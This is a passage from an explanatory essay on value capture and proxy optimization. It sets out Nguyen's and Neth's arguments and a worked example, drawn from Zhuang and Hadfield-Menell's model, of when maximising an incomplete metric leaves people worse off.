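The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values adopts a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and the simple version takes over. For example, someone buys a step counter to be healthier and ends up caring about steps. A researcher who wanted to understand something comes to want citations.

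This goes further than a response to incentives. A teacher with a test bonus may spend less time on discussion and still regret it, and removing the bonus could bring the discussions back. A captured teacher believes that high scores are what good teaching means, so would have no reason to change if the bonus were removed.

Nguyen objects to value capture because the metric distorts the values it replaces. In his reply, *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doubts that distortion alone is a sufficient objection. A proxy is a simplified stand-in for what people value, and it also lets them make decisions when their full values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leaves people worse off.

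In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, continually raising a score that leaves out some of what people value eventually pushes everything left out to its lowest level. Suppose a person cares equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best they can do is about 3.3 units of each, for a total of 6.6. If they can measure only happiness and they maximise it, they end up with about 4.2 units of happiness and no beauty.

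| Happiness and beauty at the start | Total at the start | Total after maximising happiness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 and 3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | −1.8 |
| 3.3 and 3.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −2.4 |

The same single-minded pursuit slightly helps the person in the first row and badly hurts the other two. Neth points out that the unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result arise only if the omitted things can fall far enough, and in the first row they cannot. The result's condition also excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, although proxies can fail on such scales too.

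Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds when the best achievable state has more than the minimum of at least one thing the proxy omits, so maximising the proxy cannot lead to that state. Neth compares this to bargaining over a fixed budget, where the omitted values are like parties without a representative and a fair settlement would not leave them all with nothing. Actual Balance holds when the present state has more than the minimum of some omitted thing, and reducing that thing to its minimum would always make matters worse than they are now. Maximising the proxy must then eventually do more harm than leaving things alone. The second and third rows of the table meet this condition, but the first does not.

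Actual Balance plays a similar role to default effort in the teacher's case. The Indian teachers who were often absent had little unrewarded teaching to lose, like the person in the first row, while conscientious teachers are more like the person in the second row. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. Counting may improve research at first, but if the department never stops pushing the count up, its members flood journals with variations of the same paper.

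The results apply only to the long run. They do not establish when a step counter starts to do harm, and a person who stops early may only benefit. Neth therefore considers a cautious strategy of pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when life seems to be getting worse, and then looking for a better one. This requires only noticing whether things are improving or getting worse, not measuring everything of value.

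A person is better placed than a school district to notice when a metric is harming something it doesn't measure. A runner can feel that running has stopped being fun, but district officials don't experience their pupils' loss of curiosity. This advantage lasts only while the runner still judges the metric by their original values. If Nguyen is right that a metric can replace those values, a runner who now cares only about distance will see the numbers rising and find no reason to stop.
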